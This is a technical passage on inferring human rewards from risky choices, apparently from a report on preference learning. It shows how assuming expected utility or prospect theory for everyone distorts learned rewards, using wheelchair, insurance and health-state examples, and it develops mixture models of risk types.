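Because w(0.01) is about 0.040, Ann and Ben both accept a delay of about 0.04 minutes at a 1% risk. An expected-utility learner divides that delay by the 1% risk and infers a collision cost of 3.97 for both. This is correct for Ann, but for Ben it is about four times his true cost. The error doesn't show up in the data, because the learner predicts Ben's choices at a 1% risk perfectly.

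Then visiting hours begin and the risk rises to 50%. Ann now accepts a delay of 1.98 minutes, but Ben accepts only 0.45, because w(0.5) is about 0.454. The learner still treats them alike, so if the corridor will clear in 1.5 minutes, the wheelchair makes Ben wait. His regret, the value he loses because the wheelchair acted on the wrong model, is 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05 minutes.

Assuming prospect theory for everyone causes the opposite error. A learner that fixes g at 0.69 divides Ann's 0.04 minutes by a weight of 0.040 and infers that she would wait one minute to avoid a certain collision, a quarter of the true figure. At a 50% risk, it will make her wait at most 0.45 minutes. If the corridor would clear in one minute, the wheelchair pushes through, and Ann's regret is 0.98 minutes.

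The size of both errors depends on the risk at which the learner observed the choices:

| Collision risk | Delay Ben accepts | Ben's collision cost, assuming expected utility (true value 1) | Delay Ann accepts | Ann's collision cost, assuming prospect theory (true value 3.97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 8.4 | 0.004 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 3.97 | 0.040 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 1.7 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
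| 50% | 0.45 | 0.91 | 1.98 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.86 | 3.57 | 4.6 |

At a risk of about 38%, Ben's weight equals the true probability and both learners get both people right. The errors change direction above that point but stay small, and all the large errors come from rare events.

### Risk attitude written into the reward

The learner inflates Ben's collision penalty because it records his attitude to rare events as a preference, and it gives no sign of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a reward fitted under the wrong decision model is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

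Insurance choices show how large these errors can be when real money is at stake. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied how households choose deductibles, the part of a claim that they pay themselves. Their model allowed for ordinary risk aversion (curved utility), loss aversion and probability weighting (distorted probabilities) at once. In the working-paper version, they report that ordinary risk aversion was small, loss aversion was absent and probability weighting was large.

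Suppose a household has a 4% chance of making a claim and pays $20 to lower its deductible by $250, a reduction worth $10 on average. With g = 0.69, a 4% chance has a weight of 0.097, so a household like Ben would pay up to $24. An expected-utility learner has to explain the same purchase by the curvature of the utility function. If it uses the exponential function U(x) = −exp(−r·x), it needs an r of at least 0.0054. A household with that r would refuse any coin flip on which it could lose $130, however large the prize. The learner would then keep the household away from many worthwhile risks because of one insurance purchase. The learner can't tell from deductible choices alone whether a household distorts the odds or misjudges them, but curvature is the wrong explanation in both cases.

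Health economists run into the same problem when they score states of health between 0 (as bad as death) and 1 (full health). In a standard gamble, they ask what risk of death a person would accept for a cure. In a time trade-off, they ask how many years of life the person would give up for one. The two methods should give the same score but typically don't. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, measured each person's loss aversion, probability weighting and utility for length of life, and used these to correct the scores of three health states. After the correction, the methods no longer differed significantly. Each method's uncorrected scores had therefore partly reflected people's attitudes to risk or loss, as well as how much they valued health.

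Such corrections can go too far. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* compared corrected scores with scores that respondents had confirmed after thinking about the purpose of the exercise. The corrected scores were generally lower, so either the respondents missed some of their own biases or the correction removed something they valued. Corrections can also add noise. In *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, correcting for loss aversion lowered the average adult score of one middling health state from 0.61 to 0.39 and raised the standard deviation from 0.36 to 1.13. Full health is 1 on this scale, so errors in measuring each person's λ probably account for much of that spread.

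### Forecasts that fail when the probabilities change

A learner with the wrong collision cost for Ben can still predict his choices as long as the risk stays at 1%. Its errors appear when the odds change, and this problem can arise even within expected utility. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) model a person with a reward function for the task and a utility curve over the total reward. They prove that two utility curves can both explain everything a person did in one environment, yet have no best course of action in common once the probabilities change. Observing the person in several environments narrows down the possible curves. But their model has no probability weighting, so it would still represent Ben's preferences incorrectly.

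*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik et al., 2020) compared how well a risk-neutral model and cumulative prospect theory predicted people's choices. In an online study, 30 people imagined driving toward a yellow light. They would be fined $500 for running a red light, but if they stopped, they would be fined for returning a rental car late. Most chose to stop whether the chance of a red light was 95% or 5%, although accelerating was better on average at 5%. The two models were about equally accurate at 95%, but prospect theory was significantly more accurate at 5%.

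In a second task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most people built the stable tower. A robot that used the risk-neutral model kept reaching for the cups its partner wanted. In a laboratory test with ten people, human-robot pairs finished faster when the robot used prospect theory.

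These results are stronger evidence against risk neutrality than against expected utility. A person who weighs the odds correctly will still prefer the stable tower if their utility exponent is below 0.97. Kwon and colleagues also measured both models' accuracy on the same choice shares they had fitted them to, which favors the model with more parameters. They acknowledge that the larger model could overfit when data are scarce. A developer who sees a risk-neutral learner fail should therefore try a curved utility function before concluding that users don't maximize expected utility.

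### A pooled estimate that fits nobody

Suppose a learner combines Ann's and Ben's answers and fits a single expected-utility model at the 50% risk. The average acceptable delay is 1.22 minutes, which implies a collision cost of 2.44 minutes. At a 10% risk, the wheelchair will then wait up to 0.24 minutes, while Ann would have waited up to 0.40 and Ben up to 0.17. If the corridor takes 0.3 minutes to clear, the wheelchair takes a risk that Ann would have avoided. If the corridor takes 0.2 minutes, the wheelchair makes Ben wait longer than he wants.

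A more flexible single model makes the problem harder to detect. If the learner also fits g, it can match the average delays at both 1% and 50% exactly, with a collision cost of 2.46 and g = 0.89. These estimates describe someone who minds collisions moderately and distorts probabilities slightly, which fits neither Ann nor Ben. Harrison and Rutström also got mild-looking estimates until they allowed for a second rule.

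Averaging over people who want different things also causes errors, even if they all follow the same rule. But giving Ann and Ben separate rewards is not enough here. If the model assumes that both follow expected utility, it still estimates Ben's cost as 3.97 from questions about a 1% risk and 0.91 from questions about a 50% risk.

### Parameters that waste data

One remedy is to use prospect theory for everybody and estimate g for each person. With enough varied questions, the learner will correctly estimate Ann's g as 1, but until then it has to use some of her answers to rule out distortions she doesn't have.

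Tung and colleagues measured the effects of this mistake and the opposite one in their simulation of a robot among pedestrians. The robot could take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated 50 outcomes for each action in each scene and recorded five features of each outcome: clearance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress toward the goal, smoothness of the path and number of collisions. A simulated user, which the paper calls a teacher, then compared pairs of actions.

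One teacher followed expected utility and two followed prospect theory, one with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters and the other with stronger distortions (λ = 3 and both weighting parameters at 0.5). The researchers trained an expected-utility learner and a prospect-theory learner on each teacher's comparisons, and the prospect-theory learner estimated the risk parameters along with the reward. They measured regret on new scenes and averaged it over five random seeds. Regret was how much the teacher valued its own choice minus how much it valued the learner's choice.

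| Teacher | Expected-utility learner | Prospect-theory learner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Lowest regret | Higher regret |
| Prospect theory, median parameters | Regret stays higher | Regret falls steadily with more data |
| Prospect theory, strong distortions | Regret stays higher | Regret falls steadily with more data |

Using too simple a risk model is a more serious mistake than using one with unneeded parameters. A learner with unneeded parameters can still reach the right answer with more comparisons, because its model includes that answer. The expected-utility learner can't represent the prospect-theory teachers, so more data only increase its confidence in a distorted reward.

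All the users in this experiment were synthetic, and each followed one rule throughout. The researchers chose the learner in advance, and neither learner inferred a user's type. The results show how much a correct match helps, but not whether a system could find the match by itself.

Two details of the design also affect the size of the gap. The experiment uses Prelec's weighting function, exp(−(−ln p)^γ), but takes its median parameters from Tversky and Kahneman's different formula. With the loss parameter of 0.69, Prelec's function weights a 1% risk at 0.057 instead of 0.040, so this teacher distorts rare risks more than the original median implies. Each action also has only 50 simulated outcomes, so no outcome can have a probability between zero and 2%, and the experiment leaves out the very rare collisions for which Ben's error was largest.

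### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

No model of human choice is exactly right, so a developer needs to know whether a slightly wrong one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the choice model's error by its divergence from the person's behavior, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability.

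The discouraging result is that, in tasks with a continuous range of actions, the learner can get a person's reward badly wrong even when that person behaves almost exactly as the assumed model predicts. Such a person is possible for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, and the squared error is more than half the largest possible. But the person would have to behave very strangely. In the paper's example, the relative likelihood of actions right around the recorded one jumps by a factor of a billion when the reward parameter drops below 0.001.

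The encouraging result rules out people like that. It assumes that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downward in the reward parameters by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes a person less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

A better model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter bound on the error, but the bound isn't useful when c is tiny, as it can be for rare risks. Suppose Ben has a choice sensitivity of 3 and can wait 0.02 minutes to avoid a 1% risk of collision. The Bradley-Terry formula gives him a 51.5% chance of waiting. For an expected-utility user with the same collision cost of 1, the chance is 49.3%. The gap is only about two percentage points, but given enough choices, the learner will fit it by raising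 the collision cost from 1 to 3.97. Here c is only about 0.0002, because choices at a 1% risk barely respond to the collision cost. The bound allows an error of about 3 in that cost, and the learner's error is 2.97.

Hong and colleagues found no such disproportionate errors in their experiments. In three grid worlds, they simulated a person who underestimated a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the learner's model of the person. They also recorded ten people playing a moon-landing game and trained a single policy to imitate all ten. As they moved the learner's model from near-perfect play toward this policy, the error in the reward fell. Because they used one policy for all ten players, the test could not detect harm from pooling people who play differently.

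#### Later results

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to measuring the error by the distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but leaves the best policy unchanged, while a small reward and its negative have similar parameters but lead to opposite actions. They instead use a distance that is zero only if two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

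The standard models do worse by this measure. They cannot guarantee a nearly correct reward after even an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities, the chances that each action leads to each outcome. This result applies to Ben because he acts exactly as an expected-utility user would if they mistook a 1% risk for a 4% risk.

For example, Ben's true reward could also include +24 for each collision and −1 for each safe passage. This addition would average zero at the 4% risk he acts on, so it wouldn't affect his behavior and no learner could detect it. At the true risk of 1%, it would average −0.75, and ten times the addition would average −7.5. Ben's choices are compatible with any multiple of the addition, so a learner that uses the true odds can be wrong by any amount.

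The theorem describes the worst case. A developer who knows that collisions are bad and safe passages are neutral can exclude such odd rewards, and then Ben's collision penalty is off by only a factor of four. Skalse and Abate mention such restrictions as a possible way to avoid their result, if the true reward satisfies them.

An error of any size in choice sensitivity is harmless by the same measure, because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if some reward close to the true one explains a person's behavior under the assumed model, the learned reward carries over to new settings about as well as that behavior would. Ben's choices meet this condition at a 50% risk, where a cost of 0.91 explains them, but not over a range of risks, because no single cost explains them at both 1% and 50%.

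More data will not remove the error. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the learner fits a Bradley-Terry model using slightly wrong beliefs about the state of the world. These beliefs add a term to the reward error that, unlike the usual sampling error, does not shrink with extra comparisons. For Ben, the corresponding term comes from the gap between the 1% that the learner assumes and the 4% that he acts on.

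A learner generally can't work out a person's decision rule from the same choices it uses to infer their reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behavior alone does not determine both, so a learner has to assume the rule or learn it from other data. For example, no number of choices at a 1% risk can distinguish Ann from Ben. The economists' approach works because they assume a short list of rules and ask about many different probabilities.

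Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that nobody will ever remove all misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Developers therefore need to know how much of it they have to remove.

### What distorted choices reveal

A learner that knows about a distortion can avoid the error and sometimes infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several kinds of bias in 20 small random environments. The learner computed the exact probability of each of 64 possible rewards from the person's actions. With enough data and the correct model, it did better than with a rational person for some setting of every kind of bias except one.

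Biased people can be more informative because their behavior sometimes depends more on what they want. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward, so the learner gained almost no information from them (0.004 out of a maximum of about 1.39). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead overtook if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so the learner gained more information from them (0.70).

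The exception was what the paper calls prospect bias. This result is weaker evidence against prospect theory than it seems, because the simulated bias only transforms the rewards nonlinearly and gives losses more weight, without changing the probabilities. Two other biases in the study, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, do change the probabilities, and both improved the inference.

Ben's case illustrates how probability weighting could help a learner. At a 1% risk, his acceptable delay changes by 0.04 minutes for each unit of collision cost, compared with 0.01 minutes for an expected-utility user. If both users are equally noisy, a learner that knows Ben's g learns as much about his collision cost from one choice as it would learn about the other user's from 16. At a 50% risk, Ben's choices are about 18% less informative than the other user's. None of these studies tested this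 with real users, and the advantage disappears if the learner gets g wrong.

Noise in a person's choices can help for a similar reason. A person who always picks the best option never shows how much better it is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds the same limit for a person who is still learning a task. If the reward learner knows only that the person's average regret shrinks toward zero, it can identify only the preferred action in each state. It can bound the error in the whole reward function if the person's mistakes follow a Bradley-Terry-like pattern, where worse mistakes are rarer.

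Using the wrong model wastes this information and can mislead the learner. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as merely noisy, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. In many cases, the learner did better than with the noisy-rational model if it assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong parameter, or one form of short-sightedness when the person had another. These results favor sorting users into types with shared parameters, at least as a start, though they come entirely from simulated people. Treating Ben as a prospect-theory user with a g of 0.61 would put his collision cost at 0.72, which is much closer to the correct value of 1 than 3.97 is, but the same assumption about Ann would be worse than no correction.

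### When one model does little harm

If every outcome is certain, risk types make no difference. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for their utility curves, and it also holds for probability weighting, since a certain outcome has a weight of 1. An annotator who compares two finished texts is choosing between certain outcomes. A standard reward model for a chatbot therefore needs no risk types unless the options have uncertain outcomes, as two medical treatments or two investments do.

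One model is also adequate if the system will face the same probabilities it was trained on. Ben's inflated cost then yields correct forecasts, although it overstates how much he minds collisions. Moderate changes in the probabilities are also tolerable. Between risks of 20% and 60%, the cost an expected-utility learner infers for Ben varies only from 1.29 to 0.86. Using one model is most dangerous when a system learns from common risks and acts on rare ones, or the reverse.

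When one option is far better than the other, the rules usually agree. For example, neither Ann nor Ben would wait three minutes to avoid a 1% risk. In a check by Kwon and colleagues with widely separated expected rewards, people chose the better option 93% of the time. A developer can run both rules on the decisions the system will face, count how often their recommendations differ, and estimate how much the user would lose each time.

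If users differ only in how noisy their choices are, assuming the wrong choice sensitivity does not harm a reward fitted to one person, as long as nothing else fixes the scale of that reward. If each user will answer only a few questions, the data may support only a single rule. Expected utility is then a sensible default for people like Ann, but it is safe for people like Ben only if the risks stay close to the ones they were asked about.

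## Writing risk types into a reward model

When one rule for everyone isn't good enough, a developer has to combine the economists' mixture model with a reward model. In the mixture model, people differ in how they treat probabilities, but the prizes are known sums of money. A reward model has to learn what the outcomes are worth. The combined model estimates both how people treat probabilities and what the outcomes are worth, and it works only if the two can be distinguished in the choice data.

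### The combined likelihood

Each outcome o has a list of measurable features φ(o), such as the length of a delay and the number of collisions. Person i's reward for the outcome is a weighted sum of these features, r(o) = θ(i) · φ(o), where the weights θ(i) describe what the person wants. The person's risk type k supplies the rule V_k that turns rewards and probabilities into the value of an option. Tung and colleagues write the two rules as

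V_EU(A) = Σ P(o) · r(o)
V_PT(A) = Σ W(o) · v(r(o) − r₀)

Here W(o) is the cumulative decision weight, v is the value function and r₀ is the reference point. If person i belongs to type k, the Bradley-Terry formula uses V_k:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (V_k(A) − V_k(B))))

The learner multiplies these chances over all the person's choices. If people also fall into a few reward groups, each with its own weights θ(g), the learner does this for every combination of group and type and adds up the results:

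P(choices of i) = Σ over g and k of s(g,k) · L(g, k, choices of i)

The share s(g,k) is the fraction of people who belong to group g and follow rule k. The EM algorithm fits this model as before, with each combination of group and rule as a class.

Suppose some wheelchair users find a collision as bad as a one-minute delay, others find it as bad as a four-minute delay, and each group includes both risk types. The four combinations are equally common, β is 10, and the prospect-theory users have g = 0.69. A new user, Omar, waits 0.3 minutes to avoid a 10% risk of collision but refuses to wait 1.9 minutes to avoid a 50% risk.

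| Combination | Waits at 10% | Refuses at 50% | Makes both choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, cost 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Prospect theory, cost 1 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Expected utility, cost 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Prospect theory, cost 4 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Summing the rows gives a probability of 0.74 that Omar follows prospect theory and 0.73 that he has the higher collision cost. An ordinary mixture of rewards would contain only the two expected-utility rows. It would give the higher cost a probability of 0.62 and could not represent prospect theory, the more likely explanation of his choices.

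### Shared and personal rewards

The simplest design gives everyone the same reward and lets only the risk type vary. This suits users who have the same goal, such as hospital porters who all want the same deliveries made. If users' goals differ, the model can fit the resulting differences in behavior only through the risk types. An expected-utility user who minds collisions more than average may then be assigned to the prospect-theory class, because only risk type can account for the extra caution.

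Machine-learning researchers usually make the opposite simplification. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of "human types", each with its own reward function, but all using the same Bradley-Terry rule. The reward function therefore has to account for any difference in how people treat risk, which is why Ben ended up with an inflated collision penalty.

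A personal reward for every user avoids both problems but needs a lot of data from each user, since ten answers can hardly determine five reward weights. One compromise is to treat the personal weights as draws from a normal distribution and estimate its mean and spread from all users together. Liu and colleagues describe another, in which the learner predicts a person's reward from information about that person, using a matrix that allows only a few independent patterns of taste.

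If the developer uses reward groups, each group can contain both risk types (a crossed design) or only one (a tied design). Tying makes sense if what people want predicts how they treat the odds, for example if those who most dread collisions also overweight rare ones. But a tied model cannot represent two people who dread collisions equally and treat the odds differently. A crossed model with unrestricted shares of each risk type includes every tied model as a special case, because a type's share in a group can be zero.

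The table counts the parameters for a design with three reward groups and two risk types, and for some simpler designs. It uses the five reward weights of Tung and colleagues' robot and the five risk parameters of their prospect-theory learner (two exponents, λ and two weighting parameters). The expected-utility type has no risk parameters, and fixing its sensitivity at 1 sets the scale of the rewards. The reference point is also fixed.

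| Design | Reward | Risk | Shares | Sensitivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rewards, expected utility for everyone | 15 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| One reward, two risk types | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Three rewards, each tied to one risk type | 15 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Three rewards crossed with two types, independent shares | 15 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| Three rewards crossed with two types, unrestricted shares | 15 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
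| A separate reward for each of the six combinations | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Personal rewards from one bell curve, two types | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The bell curve needs a mean and a variance for each weight. A curved utility function for the expected-utility type would add one parameter to every row.

Adding risk types to an ordinary mixture of three rewards therefore takes only seven more parameters if the shares of risk types and reward groups are independent, because both risk types use the same three rewards. Sharing the rewards matters most when few users have a given combination of risk type and reward. If 20% of 200 users follow expected utility and 10% belong to the smallest reward group, only about four users are in both groups. The crossed design estimates their five reward weights using data from everyone in their reward group, whereas a model with six separate rewards has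 to estimate those weights from the four users alone.

The tied design and the six-reward design have no free sensitivity parameter for the prospect-theory type. No reward appears under both rules in either design, so a noisier prospect-theory type would look the same as one with smaller rewards.

### Whose noise?

Liu and colleagues report that a common way to model differences between annotators is to give each one a personal choice sensitivity. They note the limitation that a single number then describes the person in every context. For risk types, though, a personal sensitivity has an advantage over one shared by the whole type.

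Suppose people of the expected-utility type pick the option they value more 60% of the time, and people of the prospect-theory type do so 90% of the time. Someone who answers ten questions at random will agree with each rule about five times. Each pair of one agreeing and one disagreeing answer multiplies the odds in favor of expected utility by (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.7. After ten answers, the probability of expected utility has risen from 0.2 to 0.97, although the answers contain no information about the person's rule. If the learner fit a separate sensitivity β for each person, it would set β near zero for this one. Both rules would then give each option a probability of about one half, and the posterior would stay near 0.2.

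Personal sensitivities add roughly one parameter per user, so they made up most of the parameters in Bruhin and colleagues' model. Drawing them from a common distribution requires fewer parameters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead makes sensitivity a function of measured features, whose coefficients the learner estimates. That function also needs a fixed term, because otherwise the learner could not distinguish sensitivity from the difference in reward.

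The two rules also measure value on different scales. For example, the sure $100 was worth 9.55 to Ruth and 57.5 to Paul. A developer can remove this difference by converting each option's value into its certainty equivalent, the sure reward that the person finds just as good. The sure $100 is then worth 100 under both rules, so both types can reasonably share one β.

### The reference point

For money, a natural reference point is what the person has now, but a learned reward has no equally obvious one. In Tung and colleagues' simulation, the true reward adds 0.30 for each unit of progress and subtracts 0.25 for each collision. A trip with one unit of progress and one collision therefore scores 0.05 if the other features are zero. With a reference point of zero, this trip counts as a small gain, so loss aversion doesn't apply to the collision.

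If the person instead expects to arrive without a collision, the reference point is 0.30 and the trip with a collision is a loss of 0.25. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponents and λ, the gap in value between the trips with and without a collision grows from 0.28 to 0.66. A learner with the wrong reference point would have to compensate by changing the collision weight or λ.

The reference point can be learned from data. For product recommendation, *E-commerce Recommendation with Weighted Expected Utility* (2020) treats a product's past ratings as the possible outcomes of buying it and learns a reference rating for each user along with a probability weighting function. A four-star outcome can then be a gain for one user and a loss for another. When each user has answered only a few questions, it is safer to use one reference point for everyone, preferably one stated in the questions, such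 as "compared with your usual trip."

The learner can estimate a reference point or a constant term in the reward, but not both, because adding an amount to every reward has the same effect as lowering the reference point by that amount. Under expected utility with a linear utility function, the constant cancels out, so ordinary reward models can ignore it.

### Quantities that can stand in for one another

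The reference point and the constant are one of several pairs that a learner can confuse.

| Pair | Why they look alike | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scale and sensitivity | Larger rewards and a smaller β give the same choices | Fixing one of them |
| Loss aversion and sensitivity | If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all the values | Options that mix gains and losses |
| Weighting and the reward for a rare outcome | At one probability, either can explain the person's caution | The same outcome at several probabilities |
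| Curvature and the reward function | A curve applied to a flexible reward is just another reward | A restricted form for the reward |
| Curvature and weighting | Either can explain one cautious choice | Varying stakes and odds separately |

If a neural network scores whole outcomes, the expected-utility type needs no curvature parameter, because the network can learn the curved utility directly. *IncVNM* (2026), a recommender for products with random outcomes, similarly learns a piecewise-linear utility function. It fixes the function at both ends, prevents it from decreasing and limits its steepness. It also assumes that every user follows expected utility.

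With a weighted sum of features, the learner can estimate curvature separately, but only because the developer has ruled out other explanations. A user who minds a second collision less than the first may have a curved utility function, or their reward may not be proportional to the number of collisions. A weighted sum assumes that it is proportional, so the learner attributes the difference to curvature.

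Varying the stakes and odds separates utility curvature from probability weighting. The table shows what two people would pay to avoid a possible loss. The first has the exponential utility function from the previous section, with r = 0.001. The second values money linearly but weights probabilities by Prelec's function, with γ = 0.8.

| Possible loss | Curved utility | Weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
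| 10% chance of losing $500 | $63 | $71 |
| 10% chance of losing $1,000 | $159 | $142 |
| 20% chance of losing $500 | $122 | $116 |

Doubling the stakes multiplies the first person's price by 2.5 and the second person's by exactly 2. Doubling the chance multiplies their prices by 1.9 and 1.6, respectively. A learner that varies only the stakes or only the chance has much less information to learn from.

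Behavior alone does not determine both the reward and the decision rule, so some restriction is always necessary. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes the general task as fixing some parts of a decision process and learning the rest. Fixing everything except the reward hides biases we may want to study.

### Types whose members differ

So far, we have assumed that everyone of a given type has the same risk parameters. If the parameters vary within a type, a very risk-averse expected-utility user may look like a prospect-theory user with mild distortions, and it is no longer obvious that the data determine each type's share. Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, prove that the data do determine the shares under certain conditions.

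The households in their model choose car insurance deductibles for collision coverage, which pays for crashes, and comprehensive coverage, which pays for theft, fire and similar losses. Some households follow expected utility with an exponential utility function, each with its own r. The others, each with its own γ, follow Menahem Yaari's dual theory, in which people value money linearly but distort probabilities. The dual theory is prospect theory without a reference point, loss aversion or a curved value function. Unlike prospect theory, it does not contain expected utility as a special case. The two types coincide only when r = 0 and γ = 1.

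The proof works because someone who overweights rare events is especially keen to insure against the rarer claim. In the data, the average household has an 8.1% chance of a collision claim and a 2.3% chance of a comprehensive claim. Suppose the only deductibles are $1,000 and $500. An expected-utility household with r = 0.001 would pay $79 for the lower collision deductible and $24 for the lower comprehensive one. A dual-theory household with γ = 0.8 would pay $62 and $28.

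Now let the insurer charge exactly $79 and $28. The expected-utility household is undecided about collision and clearly declines the comprehensive upgrade. The dual-theory household is undecided about comprehensive and clearly declines the collision upgrade. Near these prices, the fraction of all households that keep both high deductibles is

α · F(collision price) + (1 − α) · G(comprehensive price)

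Here α is the share of expected-utility households, F is the fraction of them whose risk aversion is too low for the collision upgrade, and G is the fraction of dual-theory households whose distortion is too weak for the comprehensive upgrade. If the collision price rises by a dollar, only F changes, and we can infer from the size of the change how many expected-utility households have an r near 0.001. Repeating this at other prices gives the whole distribution of r, multiplied by α. A distribution adds up to one, so this scaled version adds up to α. We can recover the distribution of γ in the same way by changing the comprehensive price.

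The proof doesn't assume a particular shape for either distribution, but it does require that prices not depend on preferences and that they vary enough in both lines of insurance. If prices cover only part of the range, the method recovers each distribution only over that part, and only up to a multiple. Each household must also have the same risk preferences in both lines and evaluate the two separately. These assumptions can be checked by repeating the argument for the households that buy the most coverage. If the two calculations give different distributions, at least one assumption is wrong.

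A preference learner has an advantage over an insurance researcher because it can set the probabilities and stakes itself (how to choose them is a separate problem), whereas the proof uses only differences in price.

#### Options that people overlook

Given the company's prices, practically no household that looked at every option should choose a $200 collision deductible, because those with little aversion to risk would do better with $250 and those with more would do better with $100. Yet about 13% of the 7,736 households in the insurance data chose $200. Barseghyan and Molinari therefore assume that each household may overlook some of the 30 combinations of deductibles, and they show that the types remain identifiable under additional restrictions. Recovering each type's share of households requires that certain patterns of overlooking options be equally common in both types.

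They estimated the model under three assumptions about which combinations households consider. The intermediate assumption excludes only combinations where the comprehensive deductible is higher than the collision deductible, which almost nobody bought. The last two columns show the average amount each type would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $500.

| Households consider | Share of expected utility | Expected-utility type pays | Dual-theory type pays |
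|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the combinations | 0.46 | $161 | $108 |
| All but the excluded ones | 0.30 | $206 | $88 |
| All combinations | 0.20 | $245 | $93 |

The model in which households overlook options reproduces the observed choices almost exactly, while the other two fit poorly, so 0.46 is the most credible of the three shares. The 0.20 share probably matches the expected-utility share in Zurich and Beijing by coincidence. For a preference learner, showing two options at a time is safest, because it may misclassify a user who picks from a long menu without reading all of it.

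For the estimates, Barseghyan and Molinari assumed that each distribution follows a flexible curve with two parameters. Four numbers therefore describe all the variation within the two types, far fewer than separate estimates for every household would require. As with other deductible data, the dual-theory type may include households that simply misjudge the risk.

The types matter for policy because they respond differently when an insurer repackages the same risks. Barseghyan and Molinari simulated merging the two kinds of insurance into one product with a single deductible. An expected-utility household can only lose from having fewer options, but a dual-theory household may gain, because it gives a 10% risk less than twice the weight of a 5% risk and so overweights the merged risk less. If households considered every option after the merger, they would gain $52 on average. If they considered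 as few options as the estimates allow, they would lose about $3 on average, which is not reliably different from zero. These figures count the distorted weights as part of what households want. If the weights are not counted, the average loss rises to about $19.

#### Are risk types stable?

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) doubts that people follow any one decision theory consistently, citing people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance. It recommends learning risk preferences from behavior instead of starting from a fixed theory. Buying both is hard to explain with expected utility, but prospect theory explains it by the overweighting of small probabilities. The example is therefore a better argument for including several decision rules than for including none.

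Insurance choices seem to offer better evidence of inconsistency, but only if we assume that households consider every option. Under that assumption, no single level of risk aversion can explain most households' choices of both collision and comprehensive car insurance. Barseghyan and Molinari's model allows for overlooked options and explains the same choices with stable preferences. But the two kinds of insurance are very similar, so we learn little from this result about whether a person's type carries over from car insurance to a wheelchair.

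### Learners that infer how people decide

Several existing learners infer something about a person's decision process together with the reward. The closest in structure, from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), uses types that describe how people discount future rewards. Some people discount so steeply at first that they take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it. A third type doesn't discount at all.

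Evans and colleagues' learner computes a joint posterior over the person's type, rewards, beliefs, discount rate and noise. In one example, a person walks through a neighborhood three times and eats at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A learner without time types concludes that the person prefers donuts. Their learner gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because the second walk included a detour that avoided the donut store. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also inferred that the person prefers the cafe.

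Replacing these types with expected utility and prospect theory would give a one-person version of the combined likelihood. It would still lack the population shares, because Evans and colleagues fix the prior in advance instead of estimating it from many people. Their examples also show that a few choices can fit more than one explanation. The detour makes equal sense if the person was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

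*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) adds prospect theory to a different set of types. Two simulated people have to leave a room by different doors without colliding. A level-1 person assumes the other will give way, and a level-2 person assumes the other is at level 1. From 100 pairs of recorded paths, the learner estimated both people's rewards and the probability-weighting parameter, while updating the probability of each level after every step. It identified the level correctly in 86% of cases for one person and 92% for the other.

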